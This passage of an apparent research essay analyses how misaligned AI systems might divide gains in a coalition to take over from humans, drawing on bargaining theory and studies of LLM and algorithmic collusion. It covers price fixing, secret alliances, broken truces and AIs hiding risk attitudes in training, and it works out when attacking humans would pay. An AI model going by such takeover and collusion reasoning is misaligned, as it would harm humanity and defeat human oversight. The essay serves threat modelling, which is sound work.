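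AIs that different companies develop separately may come to follow different rules for a fair split. Training usually rewards a system for reaching agreement with its training partners, which may be unlike the partners it meets later. People seem to vary in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a study in which average offers ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies, while Western students usually offered between 42% and 48%. Some evidence also suggests that people cooperate less with partners from other cultures, though distrust of strangers could explain that just as well.

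Stastny and colleagues found that algorithms designed to cooperate often fail to do so when several fair-looking outcomes compete. This could happen in one of their games, where two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents earn the most in total by always picking up shared coins together, but this benefits one agent more than the other. A rule that also values equality would let the agent that benefits less take some coins for itself. One of the algorithms punishes any departure from the behaviour its own rule prescribes. If that rule is to maximise the total, the algorithm would treat taking those coins as cheating and retaliate, even if its partner was following the rule that values equality.

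Current language models may not differ enough for this to matter. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) measured how often pairs of models asked for equal amounts of a shared resource. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 did so in 15.9% of rounds, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash in 12.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 10.7%. Almost half of these equal splits came with worse outcomes than the models could have achieved, because their projects needed different amounts. This looks more like a shared habit than three different principles. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites research that traces fairness in language models' bargaining to pretraining on large amounts of text. Companies use much of the same text, so their models may start out with similar ideas of fairness, though later training could make those ideas diverge. The same review cites an older experiment in which training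 a negotiating model to maximise its own reward destroyed the balance between the two sides.

Different rules would do little harm if one AI were willing to give way, but an AI that accepts any offer better than its fallback is easy to exploit. If the cheap firm knew that the costly firm would accept anything above 225, it would offer 226. The costly firm does better if it can commit to refusing unfair offers. An AI might acquire such a commitment in training, by competing against many others or by imitating people who refuse unfair offers. It might also adopt one deliberately, to commit before its rival does.

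Commitments to different fairness rules can rule out every deal. Suppose the low-cost firm believes in equal relative gains and will pay no more than 281, while the high-cost firm believes in Nash's rule and will accept no less than 388. Their limits are 107 apart, so they make no deal and lose a joint gain of 326.

### Bargaining over the rule

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily let AIs agree on a rule before they discuss shares, because each rule favours one side. It says they would have to bargain over which rule to use, then over how to choose the rule, and so on "all the way down".

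Van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) examines bargaining over which rule to use for dividing. Each party announces a rule. If the two rules give different divisions, neither party may receive more than its own rule gave it, and they apply both rules again to the remaining options. They repeat this until the two divisions match. Van Damme proved that only Nash's rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem, meaning that if both parties announce it, neither can do better by announcing another rule.

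The earlier division of 100 units, where the second party can use at most 50, shows why. Suppose the first party announces the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and claims 67, while the second announces Nash's rule and claims 50. Once 67 is the most the first party can hope to get, its own rule gives it only 57. In the next round it gets 53, and its claim keeps falling towards 50. The second party never has to lower its claim, because removing other options makes no difference under Nash's rule, so a procedure that works by removing options was always likely to favour that rule.

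The rule that survives depends on the procedure. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) builds on a version by the economist Youngsub Chun in which only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule survives. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's version so that only the egalitarian rule, which gives both parties equal gains, survives. The first party in the example would prefer Chun's procedure and the second would prefer van Damme's, so they would disagree about the procedure instead of the rule.

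Because of this regress, reasoning about procedures isn't guaranteed to end the dispute, but the parties may still agree. Cartel members face the same regress, and they often end it by using a figure that everyone already has, such as last year's sales or each firm's capacity. AIs might do the same with their computing power, although they could then argue about how to measure it, as OPEC's members argue about baselines.

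### Why the AIs might settle anyway

The losses from failing to agree are a strong reason to compromise. A costly firm that refuses 281 on principle gives up a gain of 56 and deprives the cheap firm of a gain of 270. AIs that could take control of the world would have far more to lose. If one of them sees that the other has already firmly committed to certain terms, it does best to accept them. But if both commit at the same time, each could find out too late that the other has done so. The prospect of large losses can also encourage commitments, because a rival is more likely to give way when it has more to lose.

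A party can protect itself without refusing every unfair offer. Suppose the costly firm thinks 388 is fair and the cheap firm offers 281. The cheap firm would keep 1,359 if the offer succeeded and 1,089 if it failed, while the fair division would give it 1,252 for certain. It therefore gains nothing from the low offer if the costly firm refuses at least 40% of the time. The costly firm could refuse at random at about that rate, so most disagreements about fairness would still end in a deal. But the risk of failure would still be large, and the costly firm would have to convince its rival that it would refuse.

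Stastny and colleagues studied more flexible agents, which can follow several rules and look for one that their partner also accepts. These agents cooperated significantly more often. But the more rules an agent will accept, the easier it is for its partner to insist on the one that benefits the partner most.

Two language models sometimes fail to agree even when both could gain. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), models bargaining on behalf of vehicles reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 trials. They generally agreed more often when they had fairness-oriented goals than when both were aggressive. Every failed negotiation included an escalating conflict, compared with 2.7% of the successful ones. These models had nothing of their own at stake, so the results are weak evidence of what far more capable AIs would do if they were dividing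 the world's resources.

An AI's refusal of a proposed division before an attack would also rarely be final. Unless the AIs' commitments were irrevocable, having different rules for fairness would probably delay an attack on humans more often than prevent one.

Highly capable AIs might also agree by reasoning their way to the same axioms. Nash's rule is a plausible result, because in a model Kıbrıs describes, two parties take turns making offers, and the outcome approaches Nash's as they become more patient. Different rules also give the same division more often than their formulas suggest. In the duopoly with side payments, Nash's rule, the egalitarian rule and Kıbrıs's version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule all give the high-cost firm 388. The main remaining dispute is whether a stronger party should get only a better starting point or also a larger part of the gain.

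More than seventy years after Nash's paper, human theorists still disagree about which division is fair. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, derive Nash's division if the parties can't revise their claims and Kalai and Smorodinsky's if they can revise them freely. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which division a society could most easily sustain when its members can depart from the norm at a cost. Depending on the technology available, the answer can be Nash's division, Kalai and Smorodinsky's or an equal split of the money. Peitler, an economist at the University of Vienna, argues that neither Nash's rule nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's is fully rational and defends a third. AIs might be better than economists at finding the strongest arguments, but they would also know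 which axioms would give them a larger share. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that training will reliably produce systems that set this knowledge aside.

Bad bargainers might also never become powerful enough to threaten humans. An AI that kept wrecking good deals would acquire fewer resources than one that closed them, so any that did become a threat would probably be competent negotiators. This seems right for ordinary deals, which AIs could practise many times. It is less convincing for a takeover, which nobody can practise and which would involve partners unlike those met in training. An AI may also succeed in ordinary deals partly by being tough, because it gains by refusing low offers as long as most of its partners give in. And if one of two poor bargainers conquered the other, humans would face a single, stronger opponent.

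The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that developers try to prevent wars between AIs by letting their systems bargain with each other in shared training environments or tournaments, so that the systems learn compatible habits. That could work well if the systems are aligned, but it would also teach misaligned systems how to divide what they take from humans.

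## How algorithms and language models have shared collusive profits

Researchers can observe how AI systems divide a gain, even though theorists disagree about how two parties should divide one. In most of the experiments, learning programs or language models run competing firms in a simulated market, where they can earn more by holding back output or keeping prices high. Few of these studies measured who got the extra profit. The most detailed one that did, by Martin and colleagues, examined a duopoly whose firms have different costs.

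### Two learning programs with unequal costs

Martin and colleagues used a separate Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error, to control each firm. Each program keeps a table that estimates the present and future profit from every possible action in every possible situation. In this market, the situation was how much each of the two firms had produced in the last round, and the action was one of 16 output levels from 0 to 45 units, so each table had 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 entries. The programs started with no information about the market and could not send each other messages.

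After each round, a program revises the entry for what it has just done:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The 0.95 means that the program counts a unit of profit next round as worth 95% of a unit this round. At first it chooses its output at random, to try everything. It gradually shifts to whichever output has the highest estimate, and after a million rounds it experiments only about 3% of the time. Martin and colleagues let each pair play until neither program had changed its preferred output in any situation for 100,000 rounds, then recorded another 1,000 rounds. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of seven pairs of unit costs, ranging from 19 for both firms to 1 for one firm and 37 for the other. The firms could not make side payments.

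In all seven cases, competing firms would have produced a total of 48 units, while the programs produced about 40. When their costs were equal, the programs earned about 1,275 between them, compared with 1,152 under competition and 1,296 for a monopoly, so they captured about 85% of the possible gain from colluding. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (Schildknecht, 2026) found similar gains, of 70–90%, when replicating an influential study of programs that set prices.

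Two checks suggest that the programs had learned to cooperate rather than simply failed to learn to compete. Programs with no memory of the last round, which couldn't respond to a rival's behaviour, ended up close to competition. Martin and colleagues also made one firm switch from its usual output to the most profitable one for a single round, then followed both firms for 40 rounds. Neither firm could gain from such a move in more than 60% of runs, while the low-cost firm could gain in about 15%.

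### How the programs divided the profit

Martin and colleagues conclude that the programs ended up on or close to the Pareto frontier. They find that equal relative gains, which sets firms' profits in proportion to their fallbacks, describes the results best. But the rule's predictions depend on what counts as the fallback. The researchers tried both the profit from ordinary competition and the most a firm could earn if its rival flooded the market with 45 units. In the duopoly with costs of 10 and 28, such flooding would limit the low-cost firm's profit to 324 and the high-cost firm's to 81.

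The table below shows how each rule would divide that duopoly's profits if the firms couldn't pay each other. The last column gives each rule's typical (root-mean-square) error in predicting the programs' total profit across all seven cases.

| Rule and fallback | Costly firm | Cheap firm | Typical error in total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 225 | 1,089 | 89 |
| Equal relative gains, competition | 249 | 1,206 | 67 |
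| Equal relative gains, flooding | 286 | 1,144 | 26 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, competition | 291 | 1,136 | 29 |

Equal relative gains with the flooding fallback fits about as well as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and the two would give almost the same division. In another set of cases, where Martin and colleagues changed only the high-cost firm's costs, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule predicted total profit best. They measure the fit only for total profit, and compare the firms' individual profits with the rules only on a graph. It is therefore hard to tell which rule, if any, the programs' behaviour resembles most.

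Under the two closest rules, the high-cost firm would earn over 25% more than by competing, while the low-cost firm would earn about 5% more.

When the firms' costs are 1 and 37, competition would give the lower-cost firm a profit of 1,764 and the higher-cost firm 36, or 1,800 in total. The programs' total was also around 1,800, so one firm could gain only about as much as the other lost. Martin and colleagues write that both firms earned significantly more than under competition at every level of inequality, which can hardly be right in this case.

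Their claim about the Pareto frontier could still be true. A total of 1,800 is on the frontier if the high-cost firm earns about 79 and the low-cost firm about 1,721. Dividing profits by equal relative gains, with flooding as the fallback, gives a similar result of 70 and 1,751. In both divisions, the high-cost firm roughly doubles its profit and the low-cost firm earns slightly less than it would have under competition. The programs would then have shared no collusive gain, and the high-cost firm would have taken profit from the low-cost firm.

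The low-cost firm's program may settle on this outcome because it learns only from the results of its own moves. If producing more brings retaliation, its present output may be the best it has found. If what each AI would get without a deal likewise depends on the harm they can do each other, a system with few resources could demand a large share by threatening a lot of damage.

Martin and colleagues suggest that firms run by algorithms may be more prone to collusion when the firms are unequal. Across the seven cases, which range from equal to very unequal costs, a monopoly's output would rise from 36 to 45 units because the lower-cost firm's costs fall, while the algorithms' output stayed near 40. The algorithms therefore produced more than a monopoly would when costs were equal, and less when costs were very unequal. But holding back output does little for firms unless it raises their profits,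 and the algorithms' joint gain over competition fell from about 123 with equal costs to nearly zero in the most unequal case. On this measure, inequality made collusion less profitable, at least without side payments.

Weaker firms also did well in an experiment with language models. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms of different sizes, all run by GPT-4, chose how much to produce. Every firm earned at least its competitive profit, and the smallest earned more than twice its own. The largest firms made most of the output cuts that kept prices up, much as they do in real cartels.

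### Language models as sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. The sellers were run by the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Each round, a model received its own recent prices, sales and profits along with its rival's prices, then set a new price and wrote its reasons and a plan. The models could not communicate with each other, and their instructions specified how much to value future profit. Each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. For two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

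| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | $1.51* | 3% |
| Language model and Q-learning program, no longer learning | $1.51* | 2% |
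| Language model and Q-learning program, still learning | $1.58* | 8% |

\* Prices never settled, so this is the average of the lowest price in the last round.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows and fails with five. However, they compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Their demand formula gives competitive prices of about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. The sellers' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% higher than these. Three sellers reached the exact price that would maximise their joint profit, and four did about as well as two. Larger groups did take longer to settle, with two sellers needing 195 rounds on average and four needing 542.

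The runs that paired language models with Q-learning programs may be the most relevant to AIs with very different designs. In their notes, the language models described steady prices as a way to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning programs kept changing theirs, and prices didn't settle in any of the 20 runs. However, neither side could explain itself to the other, as two AIs planning a takeover probably could.

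Keppo and colleagues report prices but not how the sellers shared the profit. It is possible to estimate this from their demand formula and the prices at which the sellers settled in one sample run for each type of pair:

| Pair | Prices | Gain over competitive profit | Share of joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient / impatient | $1.65 / $1.60 | 18% / 34% | 35% / 65% |
| More data / less data | $1.55 / $1.60 | 24% / 11% | 69% / 31% |
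| Larger / smaller model | $1.75 / $1.80 | 54% / 34% | 61% / 39% |

In each pair, one seller charged about five cents less and took roughly two thirds of the gain, and the other accepted this. The two had the same costs and sold the same product, so every common division rule would have given them equal profits. Impatience even seems to have been an advantage, because the patient seller could not make an impatient rival care about future profit and could only accept the lower price or start a price war. These are single runs, but they suggest that collusion can survive a fairly unequal split.

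Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs for each condition. Two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price, compared with 36% more when one seller was impatient and 42% more when one had less data. They take this as further evidence that differences between sellers weaken collusion. But the patient sellers' price, $2.31, is far above the monopoly price. They lose so many customers at $2.31 that each earns only about 7% more than by competing. If both sellers in the other pairs charged their average price, they earned about 50% more when one was impatient and 43% more when one had less data. The models that differed therefore probably made more money from collusion than the identical ones.

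*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a more recent study, tested models from different developers in a market with more than two firms. It found that mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion, and that a single participant could determine how high or how stable prices were. If this holds for other kinds of cooperation, whether AIs are alike may matter less than whether one of them is unusually aggressive or erratic.

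### Splitting up products and taking turns

Language models have also divided markets by leaving whole products to each other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model run firms that could each make products A and B. One firm's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and the other's were the reverse. Neither knew the other's profits, and they could not communicate. Each would earn about 1,444 a round if they competed in both products, and 1,800 if each made only the product that was cheaper for it to make.

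In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only producer of one product. Many of the six models in the study divided the market this way. GPT-4.1 did so even when the costs were 49 and 50, and moved significantly towards division when the costs were equal. Lin and colleagues report that firms did not return to a product they had left, although one firm run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet described going back as profitable in its notes.

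This division was very easy to find. The firms' positions were mirror images, so giving each the product it made more cheaply also gave them equal profits. The firms were also told that making none of a product might sometimes be justified, which helped. When their costs were equal, they had to settle who would take which product, but neither had a reason to prefer one. By contrast, two AIs dividing the world's resources might both want the same power stations.

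Models that can talk to each other have used other arrangements familiar from cartels. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes an experiment in which models agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the profitable trades.

Some newer models make such deals and then break them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run competing vending businesses. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed that competitors split up products or set price floors. It also broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. These figures don't account for how many truces each model made, so Opus 5 may have broken more partly because it made more.

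### Bargaining over a fixed sum

In the market experiments, the sellers' choices also affected how much there was to share. Other researchers have had language models bargain over a sum of money. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five leading models acted as buyers and sellers in 15,000 negotiations. They sometimes accepted deals that lost them money, and they failed to walk away when no price could benefit both sides. Such a model might join a coalition for less than it would get by staying out. That would make an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement might not last once the model noticed its mistake.

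The size of the sum can also affect how models divide it. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tripled the margin over which a buyer and a seller were bargaining. With three OpenAI models, the buyer's average share rose from 39.9% to 52.7%. Most of the change came from the two smaller models, while the share under GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three, stayed fairly stable. Nash's rule would give the same shares whatever the size of the sum, if both sides valued money in proportion to its amount and got nothing without a deal. The split also varied by developer. Two AIs from different developers might therefore bring different habits to a negotiation, even if neither was following a principle.

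### Leaving a third party out

A coalition also has to decide who belongs to it. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of a model each try to get the most for a different group. One copy chose a plan to put to a vote, and if the plan failed, every group received its fallback. When the copies were GPT-4.1 and the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 plans passed if a majority was enough, and all 15 left one group worse off than its fallback. When all three copies had to agree, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited all three groups.

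Ali then ran 60 games under the unanimity rule with Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the vote failed because the second group rejected it. The proposer could have chosen a plan worth 57, 47 and 50, which would have given its own group more than the requested plan and every group more than the failed vote did.

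The proposers made this mistake in most games. They put forward a plan that benefited everyone in only six of the 60 games, although two of the four available plans did so and choosing at random would have worked half the time. When Ali showed the proposers how many groups each plan would benefit, the figure rose to 31. Voters accepted every plan that helped all three groups, and when a plan would have hurt a group, that group always rejected it. Most of these failures therefore had little to do with fairness. The proposers seem to have overlooked that they needed everyone's consent, a mistake that AIs capable of taking over the world presumably wouldn't make. They also had only one chance to make an offer, so they couldn't learn from a veto.

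The difference between the voting rules may be more informative. If any two of three AIs can defeat humans, two of them have a reason to agree on a division that excludes the third. If all three are needed, each can veto a division that gives it less than it would get without an agreement, so being needed would protect a weak system better than appealing to fairness would.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studied pairs of models that allied against two other players. In a bluffing game, private messages let the allies raise their average score from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, partly by agreeing never to challenge each other. On a scale where 1 means all four players earn the same, equality was 0.60 with the alliance and 0.74 without it. In a game about harvesting a shared resource, equality was 0.67 with the alliance and 0.94 without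 it, and the outsiders almost stopped earning points. The paper does not report how the allies' points were split between them.

Some alliances failed because a model chose a partner that refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 secret strategic advice to share with an ally, both accepted. The two models then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner in 97% and 95% of cases, respectively, and it refused every time. But it accepted about half of such offers when the wording no longer called the advantage unfair, so its refusal did not reliably prevent collusion.

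### Agents that all want profit

Nearly all of these agents pursued profit or points for the player they represented, though they differed in cost, patience, information or skill. None of the experiments had systems with different final goals divide resources that each sought for its own purposes. Misaligned AIs might resemble profit-seeking firms in that they would all seek energy and computing power, but they would not necessarily value a given resource equally or understand why the others sought it.

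Few studies of coalitions examine how AI systems with different goals would divide their gains. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes coalition formation among language models as almost unstudied. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) models the members of a coalition as sharing one hidden objective, so they have nothing to divide. The models that Fortune described as scheming to protect other AIs were not dividing anything either.

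The models in these experiments also had no lasting stake in the outcome. When Keppo and colleagues added an instruction not to collude, two patient GPT-5-mini sellers lowered their average price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. A misaligned AI would not give up its share so easily. It would have more reason than these models to collude, but also more reason to hold out for better terms.

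## Whether different goals make division harder or easier

Different goals can make a division easier or harder, depending on how the goals differ. If one AI wants stars and another wants planets, they may hardly need to bargain. But there may be no division that both would accept if one wants to fill the universe with something the other wants to get rid of.

### Wanting different resources

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have defeated humans and have to divide Earth and the rest of space. A values Earth at 20 and space at 80, while B values Earth at 80 and space at 20. If they split both in half, each gets 50. If A takes all of space and B takes all of Earth, each gets 80. But if both valued Earth at 20 and space at 80, any division would give them 100 in total, so one could gain only what the other lost.

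Even a small difference leaves something to trade. If B valued Earth at 40 and space at 60, both AIs would prefer space, but A would prefer it more strongly. B could then take Earth and about 29% of space, leaving the rest to A, and each would value its own share at about 57. Mathematicians proved in 1961 that two parties whose valuations differ even slightly can always find a division that gives each more than half by its own estimate. The proof assumes that they can cut the prize as finely as they like and that a share is worth the sum of its parts.

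Trading would make an attack on humans attractive at lower odds of success. In the original example, A and B gain nothing from an even split if their chance of success is 10%. If trading made victory worth 80 to each instead of 50, both would gain from joining at any chance above 6.25%.

Different goals could also settle some of the argument about how much strength should count. In the earlier case where A would probably win a war against B, their fallbacks were 40 and 10, and Nash's rule gave A 65 and B 35. If A prefers space and B prefers Earth, the same rule gives each the place it prefers, just as it would if they were equally strong. A could also demand part of Earth, but B would lose four units of value for every unit A gained. Equal relative gains would still give the stronger side much more, with 94 for A and 24 for B.

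Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about people with different moral views, says that even in a technologically advanced society, groups could have reason to trade if they value different natural resources or locations, want resources at different times, or differ in how much they mind risk. For example, a group with conventional values could take the Milky Way and leave all the other galaxies to utilitarians, and both could get nearly everything they wanted. Tomasik gives an example closer to misaligned AI. A system that makes paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon for steel, while one that simulates happy minds needs stars for energy, so each could give up what it needs less.

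Some of these trades require more trust than others. Two AIs can swap planets for stars at once, but if an impatient AI takes more now in return for less later, the patient one has to trust it to keep its promise.

Two systems can sometimes use the same resources for both of their goals. Forethought calls the result a hybrid good and gives the example of a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But this can lead to a new dispute over how much each system gets. In another of Tomasik's examples, an AI that wants paperclips is twice as powerful as one that wants staples, so they would naturally divide resources two to one. If the weaker AI can design staples with room for paperclips inside, it can demand more than a third of the resources in return for including them.

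It is uncertain how much misaligned AIs would gain from trade. Forethought expects little trade between groups that value resources in proportion to their amount and care equally about all times, because each group's best use of resources is probably very specific and almost worthless to the other. Superficially similar goals can reduce the gains from trade further. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, AIs that came out of similar training might all want as much computing as possible on the most efficient hardware and disagree only about what to compute.

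### Wanting the same resources for different ends

Firms in a cartel divide money, which each can spend as it likes. AIs with different goals have no common measure of profit, but energy and computing power could partly serve as one. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and therefore suggests that humans could pay AIs in money or computing power even without knowing what the AIs want. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly suggests that a company controlled by AIs could hire AIs with very different goals and let them use a small share of its resources for their own purposes.

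A common currency is especially useful for dividing things that lose their value when split. In a procedure named after the mathematician Bronisław Knaster, each party states what an item is worth to it, the highest bidder takes the item, and payments compensate the others. Suppose A values a rocket launch site at 40 units of energy and B values it at 20. Each is entitled to half of its own valuation, which is 20 units for A and 10 for B. A takes the site and pays the 20 units above its share into a pot. B takes its 10 units from the pot, and they split the remaining 10 equally. A ends up with a net gain of 25 units and B with 15, so each has 5 more than half of what it thought the site was worth.

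MacTutor's *Knaster* describes an inheritance divided in this way. One heir gets a car and £68,100, another gets no items but £79,700, and each ends up with £4,900 more than an equal share by their own estimate. The procedure assumes everyone bids honestly. If A claimed the site was worth only 21, A would still win it and would give B about 10 units instead of 15.

Energy and computing power would still be worse than money in some ways. Firms can usually spend money on whatever they need, because other people accept it. If A and B had taken everything, neither could trade with anyone else, and computing power would be worth only what each could do with it. An AI that needed iron might have little use for more chips. Handing over energy or computing power also makes the recipient stronger, which could worry the giver if the recipient might later attack.

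A and B might also find it hard to tell whether they had gained equally, since there is no obvious way to compare paperclips with mathematical proofs. Nash's rule avoids this problem because it needs no common unit. The AIs could instead ignore satisfaction and each take half of the energy, which both can measure. This would be simple, but they would miss any gains from trade.

### Diminishing returns

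The original example left out diminishing returns, which an AI has if each further unit is worth less to it than the one before. Suppose A values *s* units at √*s*. It then gains from joining the attempt if

0.6 × √*s* > √5

which means a share above 5 / 0.36 = 13.9 units. It needed only 8.3 when its returns did not diminish. The table shows how the example changes if A and B both have the same kind of returns.

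| Value of *s* units to each AI | Smallest share worth joining for | Bargaining range for A | Chance of success at which an even split matches the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 8.3 | 8.3–91.7 | 10% |
| Square root of *s* | 13.9 | 13.9–86.1 | 32% |
| Fourth root of *s* | 38.6 | 38.6–61.4 | 56% |
| No value beyond the first 5 units | None | None | 100% |

An AI that wants only the 5 units it already has would not join for any share, because joining would give it nothing it wants and a 40% chance of losing everything. But it would do better to join if it saw more than a 40% chance that humans would otherwise shut it down or confiscate what it has, provided that A would let it keep its 5 units after a victory.

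Forethought recommends that companies deliberately train AIs to have sharply diminishing returns. In its main example, an AI with *w* dollars' worth of resources values them at

1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

This value never rises above 1, however large *w* becomes. A 50% chance of the whole universe is therefore worth about 0.5 to the AI, while a 51% chance of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), which is very slightly more. If such an AI already had $400 and would lose it in a failed attack, it would join only if the chance of success were above 98%. Another AI could not tempt it with a bigger share, because it would care almost entirely about its chance of being paid. Humans might also be able to keep it loyal for very little money.

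It is unclear whether companies can train AIs to be risk-averse when the stakes are high. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* describes an experiment that trained a small Qwen model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. The model chose a safe option labelled "Cooperate" 2.45% of the time before training and between about 46% and 67% after it, depending on the method. That is a large improvement, but the trained model still often gambled. The result is also weak evidence about much more capable AIs, which might have reasons to hide their attitude to risk during training.

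Diminishing returns also matter less when the prize is very large. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that once groups have satisfied the needs that require few resources, they may be left with desires that have no such limit, such as collecting galaxies. Suppose each AI values its first 5 units at 20 each and every further unit at 1. Each would need 71.7 of the 100 units to join, so A and B could not both get enough. If the prize were 1,000 units, an even split would be worth 357 to each at the time of joining, compared with a fallback of 100, so both would join. Space has so many more resources than Earth that even a weak desire for more could outweigh an AI's caution.

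Diminishing returns would make A and B more willing to settle after a victory. If they could fight over all 100 units with even odds and nothing destroyed, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would accept no less than 50 units. An AI with square-root returns would accept anything above 25, because the gamble would be worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as a certain 25 units. Diminishing returns protect humans by discouraging AIs from joining an attack, but they also make the coalition more likely to hold together if it wins.

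AIs could also have increasing returns to resources. Tomasik imagines an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size. It would rather have a 50% chance of turning all the matter in the universe into one huge brain than a guaranteed half of the matter. In the original example, such an AI would join for a share of only 6.5 units, but after a victory it would rather gamble for everything than split evenly. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

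### Goals that concern the whole world

So far, each AI has cared only about its own share, but it might also care about what the other does with its share. Suppose A wants to run a kind of computation that B wants nobody to run, and humans currently prevent it. B still values each of its own units at 1, but it also loses 1 for every unit that A has. An even split is then worth 50 − 50 = 0 to B. B would join only if A took less than 45.8 units, so A's bargaining range shrinks from 8.3–91.7 units to 8.3–45.8. If B lost 10 for each of A's units, the range would disappear.

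They might solve this with rules about how A uses its resources. Tomasik compares the problem to pollution. People who want to prevent suffering could give others stars and planets in exchange for using algorithms that don't cause it, even if these are slightly less efficient. If avoiding the computation that B dislikes made A's resources 10% less useful, A would need 9.3 units to join and B would accept any split that left A less than 91.7, which would restore almost the whole original range. However, B would have to keep checking what A did in its own territory, and the rules would work only if the harm were a side effect of A's goal rather than the goal itself.

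Goals of this kind also make an AI easier to threaten. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. A could likewise threaten to fill its territory with whatever B most wanted to prevent. If B foresaw this, it might prefer to leave humans in control, since a victory over them would give A the means to carry out the threat.

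### Indivisible goods

Some goods are worth little unless one party gets all of them. Fearon considers this a possible cause of war, citing the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. He doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can pay each other, bring other issues into the deal or take turns. Rulers once bought, sold and partitioned land quite freely. Fearon thinks that domestic politics, including nationalism, has often made such deals harder. AIs would have no voters to satisfy, so they might be freer to make such deals.

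AI systems with different goals could still find a few things hard to divide. Two AIs might have to decide which would control a single worldwide defence system. They might also have goals that require the whole universe, such as running it as one enormous experiment. If neither could offer the other enough to give way, they could hold a lottery. According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

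In the original example, a coin toss for all 100 units is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 to each AI when it decides whether to join, the same as an even split. AIs with diminishing returns would find the toss less attractive than an even split. If they value resources at the square root of the amount, the toss is worth 3 and their fallback is worth 2.2, so they would still join. If they value resources at the fourth root of the amount, the toss is worth 0.9 and the fallback 1.5, so both would stay out, although they would have accepted an even split.

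Timing is another problem with lotteries. If A and B tossed the coin before they attacked, the loser would have no reason to take part. If they tossed it afterwards, the loser might have enough weapons to ignore the result. Unlike a Mafia family that loses a draw for one contract, the loser also couldn't expect more draws later.

### Are the AIs in a zero-sum contest?

People who write about AI risk disagree about whether AIs with different goals would be in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is always an equal loss for the other. Some argue that they would be if their goals were far-reaching enough. On this view, two AIs that want to rebuild the galaxy in very different ways cannot both get everything they want, so any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the other. Others argue that both AIs would rather kill all humans and toss a coin for the universe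 than give humans time to switch them both off.

The disagreement depends partly on how bad it is for one AI if the other wins. The table shows each AI's payoffs when their goals are unrelated and when they are exact opposites.

| Outcome | Unrelated goals (A / B) | Opposite goals (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | 1 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| B gets the universe | 0 / 1 | −1 / 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
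| A and B toss a coin for it | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 |

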